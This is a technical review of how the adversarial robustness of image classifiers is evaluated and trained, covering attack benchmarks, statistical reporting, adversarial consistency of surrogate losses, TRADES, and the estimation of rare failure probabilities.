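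The number of images can't explain this difference, though Xie and colleagues describe it as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. They ran AutoAttack on a random 10,000 of the web photographs, because the full million would have taken months, and it left between 16.3% and 17.6%, about the same as PMA had. A more likely explanation is that many of the photographs show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class. For those photographs, the network's original prediction is a weak guess that a small change can easily alter, and the altered prediction isn't an error in the usual sense. The test still suggests that robustness measured on ImageNet may not carry over to other kinds of images.

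### Outside attackers and modern defences

Leaderboard scores are based on an attacker with full access to the network. Djilani and colleagues attacked the same networks without using their gradients, with changes of up to 4/255. TREMBA, which combines substitute models with queries, succeeded on 89.56% of images for an undefended ResNet-50 and 3.56% for an adversarially trained one. The success rate of LGV, which uses only substitute models, fell from 90.11% to 2.92%. An attack that often succeeds on undefended networks may therefore show almost nothing about a robust one.

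Switching to robust substitutes made BASES, another combined method, more successful against robust targets, but lowered its success rate on an undefended ResNet-50 from 81.08% to 17.94%. The same switch raised the success rate of GHOST, an attack that only transfers examples, from 0.53% to 8.16% on the robust Swin-L.

The defences also ranked in a different order. The network in second place on the ImageNet leaderboard mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Several attacks succeeded on it more often than on networks with basic adversarial training that ranked far lower. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary classifier makes it vulnerable to examples built on ordinary substitutes, which is plausible. These success rates are still low, and AutoAttack succeeds on far more images against the same network.

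### Sampling error

If a network keeps accuracy $a$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±1.0 for 10,000. It covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images, not the additional error from adversarial examples that the attack missed.

A comparison of two networks is more precise when both are attacked on the same images. Suppose network A withstands an attack on 520 of 1,000 images and network B on 500. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference of 2 points has a margin of 4.4 points and could easily be due to chance. But if the networks behave differently on only 60 images, with A withstanding the attack on 40 of them and B on the other 20, the margin is about 1.5 points, so A is probably more robust to this attack.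 This calculation requires the results for each image, which papers rarely print.

Even a small difference between two attacks on one network can be informative. If PMA+ breaks two images that AutoAttack missed, the lower bound on the risk for that test set rises, regardless of sampling error.

### One epsilon, one norm

Reporting accuracy at a single value of $\epsilon$ can hide a large difference between networks. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks of the same design on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothes, one against PGD with $\epsilon=0.1$ and the other with $\epsilon=0.2$. Under 20 steps of PGD with three restarts, their accuracies were 73% and 75% at $\epsilon=0.1$, but 8% and 68% at $\epsilon=0.2$.

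Durgule mainly aimed to find out whether the course of an attack reveals how robust a network is. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably show robustness, because the two networks had similar average losses at the end of the attack (0.388 and 0.440) but their accuracies at 0.2 differ by 60 points. However, the loss curves came from attacks at 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2 points, so similar curves would be expected. The study also covers only one small network design.

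Robustness in one norm is weak evidence of robustness in another. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.3, but the Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4% at an $L_2$ distance of 2.5. The $L_2$ limit lets an attacker turn six pixels from black to white, which the $L_\infty$ limit forbids. An evaluator who cares about both kinds of change can take the worst case over norms, as over attacks, and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under attack in both norms. For this network, the combined figure can't exceed 2.4%. It covers a larger set of perturbations, so it isn't comparable with a score for either norm alone.

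### Query averages

Query averages over successful attacks favour methods that fail on the hard images. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed this problem in their own results for the $L_2$ norm, with a limit of 5 and up to 10,000 queries. They therefore calculated the averages again, using only the images that all three attacks in their comparison had solved:

| Network | Attack | Failures | Average over own successes | Average over images all attacks solved |
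|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 647 |
| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA | 12.7% | 582 | 563 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 287 |
| VGG-16 | SimBA | 7.9% | 452 | 421 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 217 |

On Inception-v3, the Square Attack seems to need 69% more queries than SimBA by the first average and 46% fewer by the second. The Square Attack solved many images on which another attack failed. Judging from the table, those images must have taken about 1,900 to 2,800 queries each on average.

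The second average is fairer, but it describes only images that are easy for every attack, and it changes whenever someone adds a weak attack to the comparison. Another option is to count each failure as 10,000 queries. On Inception-v3, this gives averages of about 1,730 for the Square Attack, 2,320 for the bandit attack (the third in the comparison) and 3,970 for SimBA, but these figures depend on the 10,000-query limit. A curve of the success rate against the number of queries avoids both problems and shows what an attacker could achieve with a given number of queries.

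### Success rates with different denominators

"Attack success rate" has more than one meaning. These figures use the clean and AutoAttack accuracies that Xie and colleagues measured for the two leading ImageNet networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust error | Success among correctly classified images | Success among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.18% | 57.26% | 42.7% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
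| Mixed classifiers | 81.10% | 58.31% | 41.7% | 28.1% | 22.8% |

The last three columns describe the same attack. The robust error also includes images that the network misclassified without any attack. The mixed network has the higher robust accuracy, but the attack succeeds on it more often because that network classifies more images correctly without an attack. Swin-L would therefore rank first by success rate but second by robust accuracy.

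Djilani and colleagues report a 25.98% success rate for AutoAttack on Swin-L. They define the rate as the share of all images whose prediction changes, but the number is much more consistent with a rate computed only over correctly classified images. Readers can convert between the two measures only if they know the clean accuracy and which images were counted.

### What a complete report should state

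Someone else should be able to repeat the evaluation and compare its result with others. For that, the report needs to give:

- the exact network and every processing step around it, with its clean accuracy on the same images;
- the norm, the scale of the pixel values, and robust accuracy at several values of $\epsilon$, including one large enough that any working attack should succeed on every image;
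- the number of test images, how the evaluator chose them, and the margin of error;
- each attack's loss, steps, restarts, query limit and substitute models, with the robust accuracy it left alone and in combination with the others;
- for a randomised defence, how many runs the attack averaged and how often the network must be wrong for an image to count as broken;
- for a gradient-free attack, the success rate at several query budgets and the images it refers to;
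- which adaptive attacks the evaluator tried, why they suited the defence, and how they did on an undefended network;
- any certified accuracy for the same network and perturbation set;
- the date of any leaderboard position.

It also helps to publish the adversarial examples. For a deterministic network, anyone can then confirm the lower bound on the risk with one query per image, without rerunning the attacks.

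## Surrogate losses for training robust classifiers

Evaluating robustness means searching for the inputs that give a fixed network the highest loss, while robust training also has to choose weights that keep the loss low on such inputs. The usual method is adversarial training, which runs an attack on each batch of training images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

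The 0-1 loss is too flat to guide this adjustment, so training uses a smooth loss instead. Does a classifier that minimizes the smooth loss also minimize adversarial error?

Most of the theory concerns two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. The classifier computes one number $f(x)$ and predicts $+1$ if it is positive and $-1$ otherwise, so the margin is $yf(x)$. The adversarial 0-1 loss is 1 if any point of the perturbation set gets the wrong label. Training replaces it with a continuous function $\phi$ of the margin that never rises as the margin grows and falls to zero for large margins. Common choices are the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, and the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which is cross-entropy with two classes. The quantity to minimise is then

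$$L_\phi(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\phi\big(y f(x')\big)\Big].$$

Researchers call this the adversarial surrogate risk. Unlike the surrogate adversarial risk of Uesato and colleagues, it keeps the exact worst case and changes only the loss. We call it the training risk below to avoid confusing the two.

### Consistency without an attacker

A loss is consistent if, whenever the average loss of a sequence of classifiers approaches its lowest possible value, their error rate does too. It is adversarially consistent if the same holds for the training risk and the adversarial error.

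Without an attacker, we can check consistency one input at a time. Suppose that inputs at $x$ have the label $+1$ with probability $\eta$. If the classifier outputs $\alpha$ there, its average loss is

$$\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

For $\eta=0.7$, the logistic loss is lowest at $\alpha=\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ and the hinge loss at $\alpha=1$. Both outputs are positive, so both losses lead to the more likely label. In general, the slope of the average loss at $\alpha=0$ is $(2\eta-1)\phi'(0)$. If $\phi'(0)$ is negative, raising $\alpha$ above zero lowers the loss whenever $\eta>1/2$. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero.

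This input-by-input property is called calibration. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that calibration and consistency are equivalent in ordinary classification. With an attacker, calibration is still necessary for consistency but may not be enough.

When $\eta$ is 1/2, the expected value of a convex loss $\phi$ is lowest at $\alpha=0$, because the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ can't be below $\phi(0)$. Minimizing the loss then doesn't favor either label. This does no harm in ordinary classification, since each label is wrong half the time.

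### Why convex losses fail under attack

This indecision is harmful under attack. The perturbation sets of nearby inputs overlap, so the output at one point can affect the loss of every input within $\epsilon$ of it. If the classifier predicts different labels at two neighbouring points, an attacker can cause an error whichever label is correct.

Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, adapted an example from them that shows what goes wrong. Let the inputs be spread evenly over a ball of radius $\epsilon$, and let each label be a coin flip that doesn't depend on the input. (Their own ball has radius $\epsilon/2$, but the argument is the same.) Now define

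$$f_n(x)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,1/n & \text{at the centre}\\ -1/n & \text{everywhere else.}\end{cases}$$

1. If the label is $-1$, the attacker moves the input to the centre, which is never more than $\epsilon$ away. The classifier predicts $+1$ there and is wrong.
2. If the label is $+1$, the attacker leaves the input where it is, or moves it slightly if it is at the centre. The classifier predicts $-1$ and is wrong.
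3. The adversarial error is therefore 1 for every $n$. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an adversarial error of only 1/2.
4. In both cases the worst margin is $-1/n$, so the training risk is $\phi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\phi(0)$ as $n$ grows.
5. No classifier can have a training risk below $\phi(0)$ here, since even without an attacker the average loss at each input is at least that.

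The sequence therefore drives the training risk to its minimum while the adversarial error stays at its maximum. With the logistic loss, the numbers are:

| Classifier | Training risk | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ everywhere | 0.813 | 1/2 |
| $0.01$ at the centre, $-0.01$ elsewhere | 0.698 | 1 |
| $0$ everywhere | 0.693 | 1/2 |

We can take any classifier with bounded outputs, however bad, and divide its outputs by $n$. Its predictions stay the same, but as $n$ grows all its outputs approach zero and its training risk approaches the minimum, so the example doesn't depend on the odd behaviour at a single point. The same is true without an attacker, but then every classifier has an error of 1/2 on this distribution, so it doesn't matter which one training finds.

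The result depends on how we treat an output of exactly zero. Some earlier papers counted it as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues point out that convex losses would then fail even without an attacker, because minimizing them gives an output of zero when both labels are equally likely, and that output would have an error of 1. The classifiers here predict $-1$ at zero, which avoids the problem.

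### Losses that are adversarially consistent

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if some $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)<\phi(0).$$

When both labels are equally likely, the average loss must be lower for a classifier that commits to one label than for one that outputs zero, and no convex loss can satisfy this condition.

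Non-convexity isn't enough, because the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{m})$, is non-convex and also fails. Its values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ average 1/2 for every $\alpha$, including zero. Shifting it to the right fixes this. With a shift of 1, the loss is $1/(1+e^{m-1})$, which is 0.73 at zero, whereas outputs of $3$ and $-3$ give losses of 0.12 and 0.98, an average of 0.55.

The $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1,\max(0,1-m/\rho))$, also works. It is 1 for every misclassified input, falls linearly to 0 as the margin increases from 0 to $\rho$, and is 0 for larger margins. On the ball with $\rho=1$, the training risk is 1/2 for the classifier that outputs $-1$ everywhere and 1 for $f_n$, the same as their adversarial errors.

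Shifting isn't enough on its own either. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama had begun this line of work in 2020 with linear classifiers, for which they showed that convex losses are not calibrated. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues extended their results to other kinds of classifier in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021). Their experiments include hinge and logistic losses with a shift of 0.2, which remain convex and therefore uncalibrated. The sigmoid and ramp losses with the same shift are calibrated. (A ramp is a loss that falls in a straight line between two flat parts, like the $\rho$-margin loss.)

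Meunier and colleagues proved that a family of shifted losses is calibrated, but could not prove that it is consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed proved consistency a year later. They found that these losses work because their best outputs stay away from zero. For the $\rho$-margin loss, the best output is always at least $\rho$ in absolute value, whatever $\eta$ is, so a sequence like $f_n$ can't approach the minimum.

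These losses are harder to optimise than convex losses, which keep a steep slope for badly misclassified inputs. The $\rho$-margin loss is flat for negative margins, so an input that the attacker can push well past the boundary gives no gradient, even though such inputs most need correcting. The shifted sigmoid has a slope everywhere, but it is tiny for badly misclassified inputs.

### When convex losses still work

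A convex loss fails on the ball because the best classifier there isn't unique. The classifier that always answers $+1$ and the one that always answers $-1$ both have the lowest adversarial error, but a classifier that mixes them can have an error of 1.

Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, turned this observation into a theorem. For any distribution with a probability density, the usual convex losses are adversarially consistent exactly when the best classifier is "unique up to degeneracy", meaning that all classifiers with the lowest possible adversarial error are equivalent. Two such classifiers are equivalent if no relabeling of the inputs on which they disagree raises the adversarial error.

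Suppose the two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means $-1$ and $1$. The best ordinary classifier puts its boundary at zero. An attacker who moves each input by $\epsilon$ towards the boundary raises the error from 16% to 31% at $\epsilon=0.5$ and to 50% at $\epsilon=1$. When $\epsilon<1$, the best classifier is unique, so hinge and logistic losses work. When $\epsilon\geq 1$, the two constant classifiers are both optimal, as on the ball, and convex losses are no longer guaranteed to work.

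If the two normal distributions instead have the same mean and different variances, the best classifier is unique for every $\epsilon$. But Frank also cites a distribution for which the best classifier isn't unique at any positive $\epsilon$, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. No general method is known for checking uniqueness when inputs have more than one dimension, so nobody can check the condition directly for images.

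There is a simpler case that probably describes image benchmarks better. If inputs from different classes are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart, some classifier has no adversarial error at all, and every loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also adversarially consistent. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives a simple bound for this case:

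$$\text{adversarial error}\;\le\;\frac{L_\phi(f)}{\phi(0)}.$$

The bound holds because a misclassified point has a margin of zero or less, so it contributes at least $\phi(0)$ to the training risk. The same argument works for cross-entropy with any number of classes, since a misclassified point has a loss of at least $\ln2$. An adversarial cross-entropy of 0.1 therefore guarantees an adversarial error of at most 14.4%.

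We can also use the bound to infer a minimum loss from an error rate. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies at least 56% of test images under attack, so its true adversarial cross-entropy on those images is at least 0.39. If changes of 8/255 never alter what a picture shows, as the benchmark assumes, the lowest possible cross-entropy is close to zero. The network is therefore far from the minimum of its training loss on new images, and the inconsistency of convex losses can't be the main reason for its errors. More likely reasons are too little data, too small a network or imperfect optimisation.

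### How fast the error falls

Consistency describes only what happens in the limit. A surrogate risk bound restricts how far the error can be above its minimum (the excess error) when the average loss is a given distance above its own minimum (the excess risk).

Without an attacker, Bartlett and colleagues' bound for convex losses is

$$\Psi(\text{excess error})\le\text{excess risk},\qquad \Psi(\theta)=\phi(0)-C^*\!\Big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Big),$$

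where $C^*(\eta)$ is the lowest average loss at an input whose label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$. For the hinge loss, $\Psi(\theta)=\theta$, so the excess error is at most the excess risk. For the logistic loss, $\Psi(\theta)$ is about $\theta^2/2$, so an excess risk of 0.005 allows an excess error of up to 0.1. In the ball example, $f_{100}$ has the same excess risk of 0.005 but an excess adversarial error of 0.5, so this bound can't carry over unchanged.

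Frank's 2025 paper shows that, for losses that are adversarially consistent on every distribution, the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the excess training risk. The general theorem gives a constant of about 5.2 for the $\rho$-margin loss, but a separate argument for that loss reduces it to 1.

Convex losses need an assumption about the data. The strongest result requires that, after the attacker has moved the inputs in the most harmful way, no input has a label that is close to a coin flip. Formally, the probability $\eta^*$ of the label $+1$ after the attack must differ from 1/2 by at least some fixed amount $a>0$. Then

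$$\text{excess adversarial error}\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C^*(1/2-a)}\times\text{excess training risk}.$$

In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie in two intervals separated by a gap of at least $2\epsilon$. The label is $+1$ with probability 1/4 in the left interval and 3/4 in the right one. The attacker can't move an input across the gap, so the assumption holds with $a=1/4$. The bound is then about 5.2 times the excess risk for the hinge loss and 20 times for the logistic loss. As $a$ approaches zero, the multiplier grows without limit.

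The assumption is hard to check because it concerns the data after the attack. A distribution may satisfy it before the attack but not after. The two normal distributions don't satisfy it at all, because some inputs always lie near the midpoint, where both labels are about equally likely.

Frank also gives a bound for such cases, which requires only that the best classifier be unique. It depends on how much of the attacked data has nearly balanced labels. The bound proves that the error converges but is too loose to use as a guarantee. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, means one unit apart, and $\epsilon=0.25$, the best adversarial error is about 0.40, so no classifier can have an excess error above 0.60. With Frank's estimate for this example and the logistic loss, the bound falls below 0.60 only when the excess training risk is below about $2\times10^{-10}$. Frank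 says that some of the constants come from the method of proof, and whether much better bounds exist is an open question.

### Limited sets of classifiers

All these results assume that training can choose any function. A real network has a fixed architecture, and the weights that minimize its loss may not minimize its error.

Minimising a surrogate loss can produce a poor classifier even without an attacker. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* cites a 2012 result showing that, for linear classifiers, minimising a convex loss can give an error close to 1 even though another linear classifier has an error close to 0. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, construct a case where the two kinds of mistake have different costs. The best boundary is a straight line, but a linear model trained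 with plain cross-entropy learns a line with the wrong slope, and moving the threshold can't correct the slope.

$\mathcal H$-consistency deals with this by comparing a classifier only with others in the same set $\mathcal H$, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a given design. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis, develops bounds of this kind. They have the form

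$$E_{0\text{-}1}+M_{0\text{-}1}\;\le\;\Gamma\big(E_\phi+M_\phi\big).$$

Here $E$ is the difference between a classifier's error (on the left) or smooth loss (on the right) and the best value that any classifier in $\mathcal H$ can reach, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function. Each "minimizability gap" $M$ is the difference between the best average that a single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can reach and the average we would get by choosing the best classifier in $\mathcal H$ separately for every input.

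A large $M_\phi$ can make the bound useless even when training finds the best classifier in the set, because $E_\phi$ is then zero but the right-hand side is not. The gap is also hard to calculate for a deep network, since it depends on the unknown distribution of the data.

In the adversarial setting, Zhong proves useful bounds for the $\rho$-margin loss, but shows that no non-trivial bound for convex losses or the unshifted sigmoid can hold for all distributions. The negative result requires mild conditions, which most sets of classifiers used in practice meet. So even when the classifiers are restricted to networks, convex losses generally have no non-trivial bound that holds for all distributions. Assumptions about the data can still help, as they do when the classifier can be any function.

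### Adversarial training and TRADES

In practice, most adversarial training still uses cross-entropy. With this loss, the error is at most the training risk divided by $\ln2$, provided that the risk is computed from the exact maximum loss over each perturbation set. PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so the measured risk may be too low to bound the error, especially if training has masked the gradients.

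TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, treats accuracy and robustness as separate goals. It starts by splitting the adversarial error into two parts. One is the ordinary error. The other is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but whose predicted label changes somewhere in the perturbation set. For an input of the second kind, $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have different signs for some $x'$, so their product is zero or negative. This suggests minimising

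$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(yf(x)\big)+\max_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant that sets the balance between the terms. The second term doesn't use the label. It only penalises predictions that are close to changing.

The bound behind TRADES follows from the same split. If $\phi(0)\ge1$ (for the logistic loss, this means using base-2 logarithms), the second term is at least 1 for every input whose prediction can change, so its average is at least the share of such inputs. Adding the ordinary bound for the first part gives

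$$\text{adversarial error}-R^*\;\le\;\Psi^{-1}(\text{excess ordinary risk})+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest possible error without an attacker.

This bound holds for every classifier and every distribution, including distributions for which convex losses are inconsistent. But it compares the adversarial error with the best ordinary error, not the best adversarial error. In the example with means $-1$ and $1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the best ordinary error is 16% and the best adversarial error is 31%. The right-hand side therefore can't fall below 0.15, so training can't always make it small.

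The theory and the usual implementation differ on the ball example. With $\lambda=1$ and base-2 logarithms, the TRADES objective is about 1.52 for a classifier that outputs $-1.5$ everywhere, while for $f_n$ it approaches 2. The product term favors outputs away from zero, so the objective is correctly lower for the constant classifier.

But with more than two classes there is no single product $f(x)f(x')$, so the standard code uses cross-entropy on the clean image plus a constant, often 6, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted probabilities at $x$ and $x'$. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is close to zero when all the outputs are close to zero. On the ball, $f_{100}$ has an objective of about 0.6935, and the minimum is 0.6931, so this version fails in the same way as ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy.

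Zhong reports an experiment with smooth adversarial comp-sum losses, a family based on cross-entropy and related losses and designed using $\mathcal H$-consistency. Over three training runs per setting, they gave higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES in every setting tested, under both AutoAttack and a version of PGD that uses the margin loss. This is good evidence for these losses but weaker evidence for the theory behind them, since the losses differ from TRADES in several ways.

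### Misaligned losses under Wasserstein perturbations

Developers also use the loss to compare networks that are far from the optimum, for instance when choosing between two trained networks. Consistency doesn't guarantee that the network with the lower loss has the lower error.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* studies this problem for a more flexible attacker, who has a shared budget for the whole test set instead of a limit for each image. The average of the $p$-th power of the distance each image moves must be at most $\epsilon^p$, for a chosen $p$, so the attacker can leave some images alone and move others further than $\epsilon$. As $p$ goes to infinity, this becomes the usual limit for each image.

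Suppose three images lie 2, 10 and 14 steps from their nearest misclassified points, and $\epsilon$ is 8 steps. Under the usual limit, the attacker can break only the first image, so the error is 33%. With $p=1$, the total budget is 24 steps, and breaking the first two images takes 12. The attacker may split an image's probability between several points, so the other 12 steps can move 12/14 of the third image's probability, which gives an error of 95%. With $p=2$, the error is 82%.

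The paper proves that a loss ranks all classifiers in the same order as the robust error only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss, plus a constant that may depend on the label. The theorem holds for every $p$, including the usual limit for each image, and also when there is no attacker. It rules out cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and even the $\rho$-margin loss, because they all give different values to different correct predictions.

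The disagreement can be almost as large as possible. Take two classifiers whose outputs stay constant around each test input, so that the attacker can't change them:

| Classifier | Margins | Average logistic loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 on every input | 0.6926 | 0% |
| B | −0.01 on 99% of inputs, 10 on the rest | 0.6912 | 99% |

B has the lower loss, because its very confident correct predictions on 1% of inputs make up for being slightly wrong on all the others. This doesn't contradict the consistency results. Both losses are far above the minimum of zero, and a classifier whose loss kept falling towards zero would eventually have to get nearly every input right.

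The evidence from trained networks is more modest. The experiment compared a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks at $p=1$, $p=2$ and the usual limit. At all three settings, one of the eight had higher robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 but higher cross-entropy. The paper also shows complete reversals, in which the network with the lower loss has an error of 100% and the other has 0%. But each reversal uses a single image selected to produce it, so these cases don't show how often a developer would choose the wrong network.

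When measuring robustness, an evaluator can avoid the problem by using the smooth loss only to search for misclassified points. The proposed attack looks for a nearby misclassified point for each image, then divides the budget among these points to maximise the error directly. The second step is a linear program, so it needs no smooth loss. On the ResNet-18, with $\epsilon=8/255$, the attack reduced accuracy from 84.59% to 25.19% at $p=2$ and to 12.89% at $p=1$. Under the usual limit, where there is no budget to share, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 55.54%, compared with 58.54% for the new search.

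## Estimating how probable a failure is

Adversarial risk counts an image as a failure whether half of the allowed changes cause an error or only one in a billion does. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring that share instead. The evaluator chooses a probability distribution $p$ over changed inputs, such as the uniform distribution on the perturbation set, and asks how often a random draw $X$ has a margin $m(X)$ of zero or less:

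$$P_{\text{fail}}=\Pr_{X\sim p}\big(m(X)\le 0\big).$$

Probabilistic robustness is one minus this probability.

For the linear classifier from the start of the report, the failure probability under uniform draws falls from 1 in 64 at $\epsilon=0.4$ to about 1 in 4,600 at $\epsilon=0.34$, where the failure region is a tiny corner of the box. The adversarial risk at this input point is 1 in both cases.

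The two measures can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose classifier A fails on a fraction $10^{-9}$ of every image's perturbation set, while classifier B fails on half of the set for 1% of images and never on the other images. A has an adversarial risk of 1 and an average failure probability of $10^{-9}$. B has an adversarial risk of 0.01 and an average failure probability of 0.005.

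Such tiny failure regions are easy to produce in high dimensions. For example, if a linear classifier has weights of equal magnitude on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker can reduce the image's margin by up to ten times its size, then a tenth of the allowed $\epsilon$ is enough for the attacker to cause an error. Uniform noise over the whole $\epsilon$-box, however, causes an error less than once in $10^{20}$ draws.

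*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes the failure probability as more informative than verification, because the probability is zero if no adversarial example exists and otherwise measures how likely one is. However, a probability of zero doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. For example, a single misclassified point has probability zero under a uniform distribution, but an attacker could still find it.

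### Why plain sampling is weak

The obvious estimate is the share of random draws that fail. If the true probability is $P$, then $n$ draws all succeed with probability $(1-P)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit after a run without failures:

$$P = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A million draws without a failure show only that $P$ is probably below $3\times10^{-6}$, and lowering that limit to $10^{-9}$ takes three billion. Measuring a probability of $10^{-9}$ to within about 10% takes roughly 100 observed failures, or $10^{11}$ draws. With far fewer draws, the estimate is nearly always zero, so it can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

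### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues reach rare failures through a series of easier targets. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, works as follows when $p$ is uniform:

1. Draw $N$ random inputs and compute their margins.
2. Set a threshold that the lowest 10% of the margins reach, but never set it below zero. Record the share of inputs at or below the threshold.
3. Discard the other inputs, and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ again.
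4. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that leaves the perturbation set or raises the margin above the threshold. This spreads the copies out over the region below the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold is zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

Suppose the thresholds turn out to be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a tenth of the inputs reach each one from the one before. The estimate is

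$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1=10^{-6}.$$

With $N=10{,}000$, each factor is based on 1,000 inputs, whereas 10,000 plain draws would have only a 1% chance of producing any failures. The last factor is usually not exactly 0.1. On the linear classifier at $\epsilon=0.4$, the first threshold would be about 0.31, and 15.6% of the inputs below it fail, so the failure probability is $0.1\times0.156=1/64$.

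The random steps take most of the computation. With 1,000 steps per copy, the six-level example needs about 50 million evaluations of the network. If the copies were fully independent after these steps, the estimate would have a standard error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 185 million evaluations to match that. The saving is modest here but grows quickly for rarer failures. To reach a standard error of 10% for a failure probability of $10^{-12}$, splitting needs about 110 million evaluations and plain sampling needs almost $10^{14}$.

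If no failure exists, the threshold never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the search when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report a failure probability of zero. As with any failed attack, this result doesn't prove that the network is robust. Like other score-based attacks, a successful search produces adversarial examples, but it also estimates how much of the perturbation set makes the network fail.

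They tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 specified properties. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling used $10^{10}$ draws and about 3 minutes per property, and still missed the 8 rarest violations.

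That network has only six inputs. For image classifiers, the estimates from splitting could be checked only where failures were common enough for plain sampling to find, and there the two methods agreed. For rarer failures, the evidence is that the estimates stabilized as the number of random steps increased. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and plain sampling took about an hour.

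This is weaker evidence, because the copies can all miss the same failure region. If a small failure region is surrounded by inputs with high margins, the early thresholds may eliminate every input near it, and taking more steps from the survivors may not reach it. The estimate would then be stable but too low.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution $q$, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

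$$P_{\text{fail}}=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\left[\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\,\mathbf 1\{X\text{ fails}\}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which has a probability of $2.9\times10^{-7}$. If we draw from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead, half the draws fail, and a draw at exactly 5 gets a weight of $3.7\times10^{-6}$. About 570 draws give a standard error of 10% of the failure probability, compared with 350 million for plain sampling.

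Importance sampling relies on $q$ covering every important kind of failure. If the system also fails below −5, the true probability is twice as high, but draws from a $q$ centred on 5 almost never land there. The estimate would be half the true value, but its measured error would still be small. Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling scales badly with the number of dimensions.

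Wu and Hilton estimated how often random text makes a small language model predict a particular next token (a word or part of a word), and found that importance sampling did better overall than extrapolating from the model's internal values. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and the true rates, measured with 4.3 billion random texts, lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Their extrapolation method splits each recorded internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different states, turning 65,536 states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It needs no example of the rare output, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

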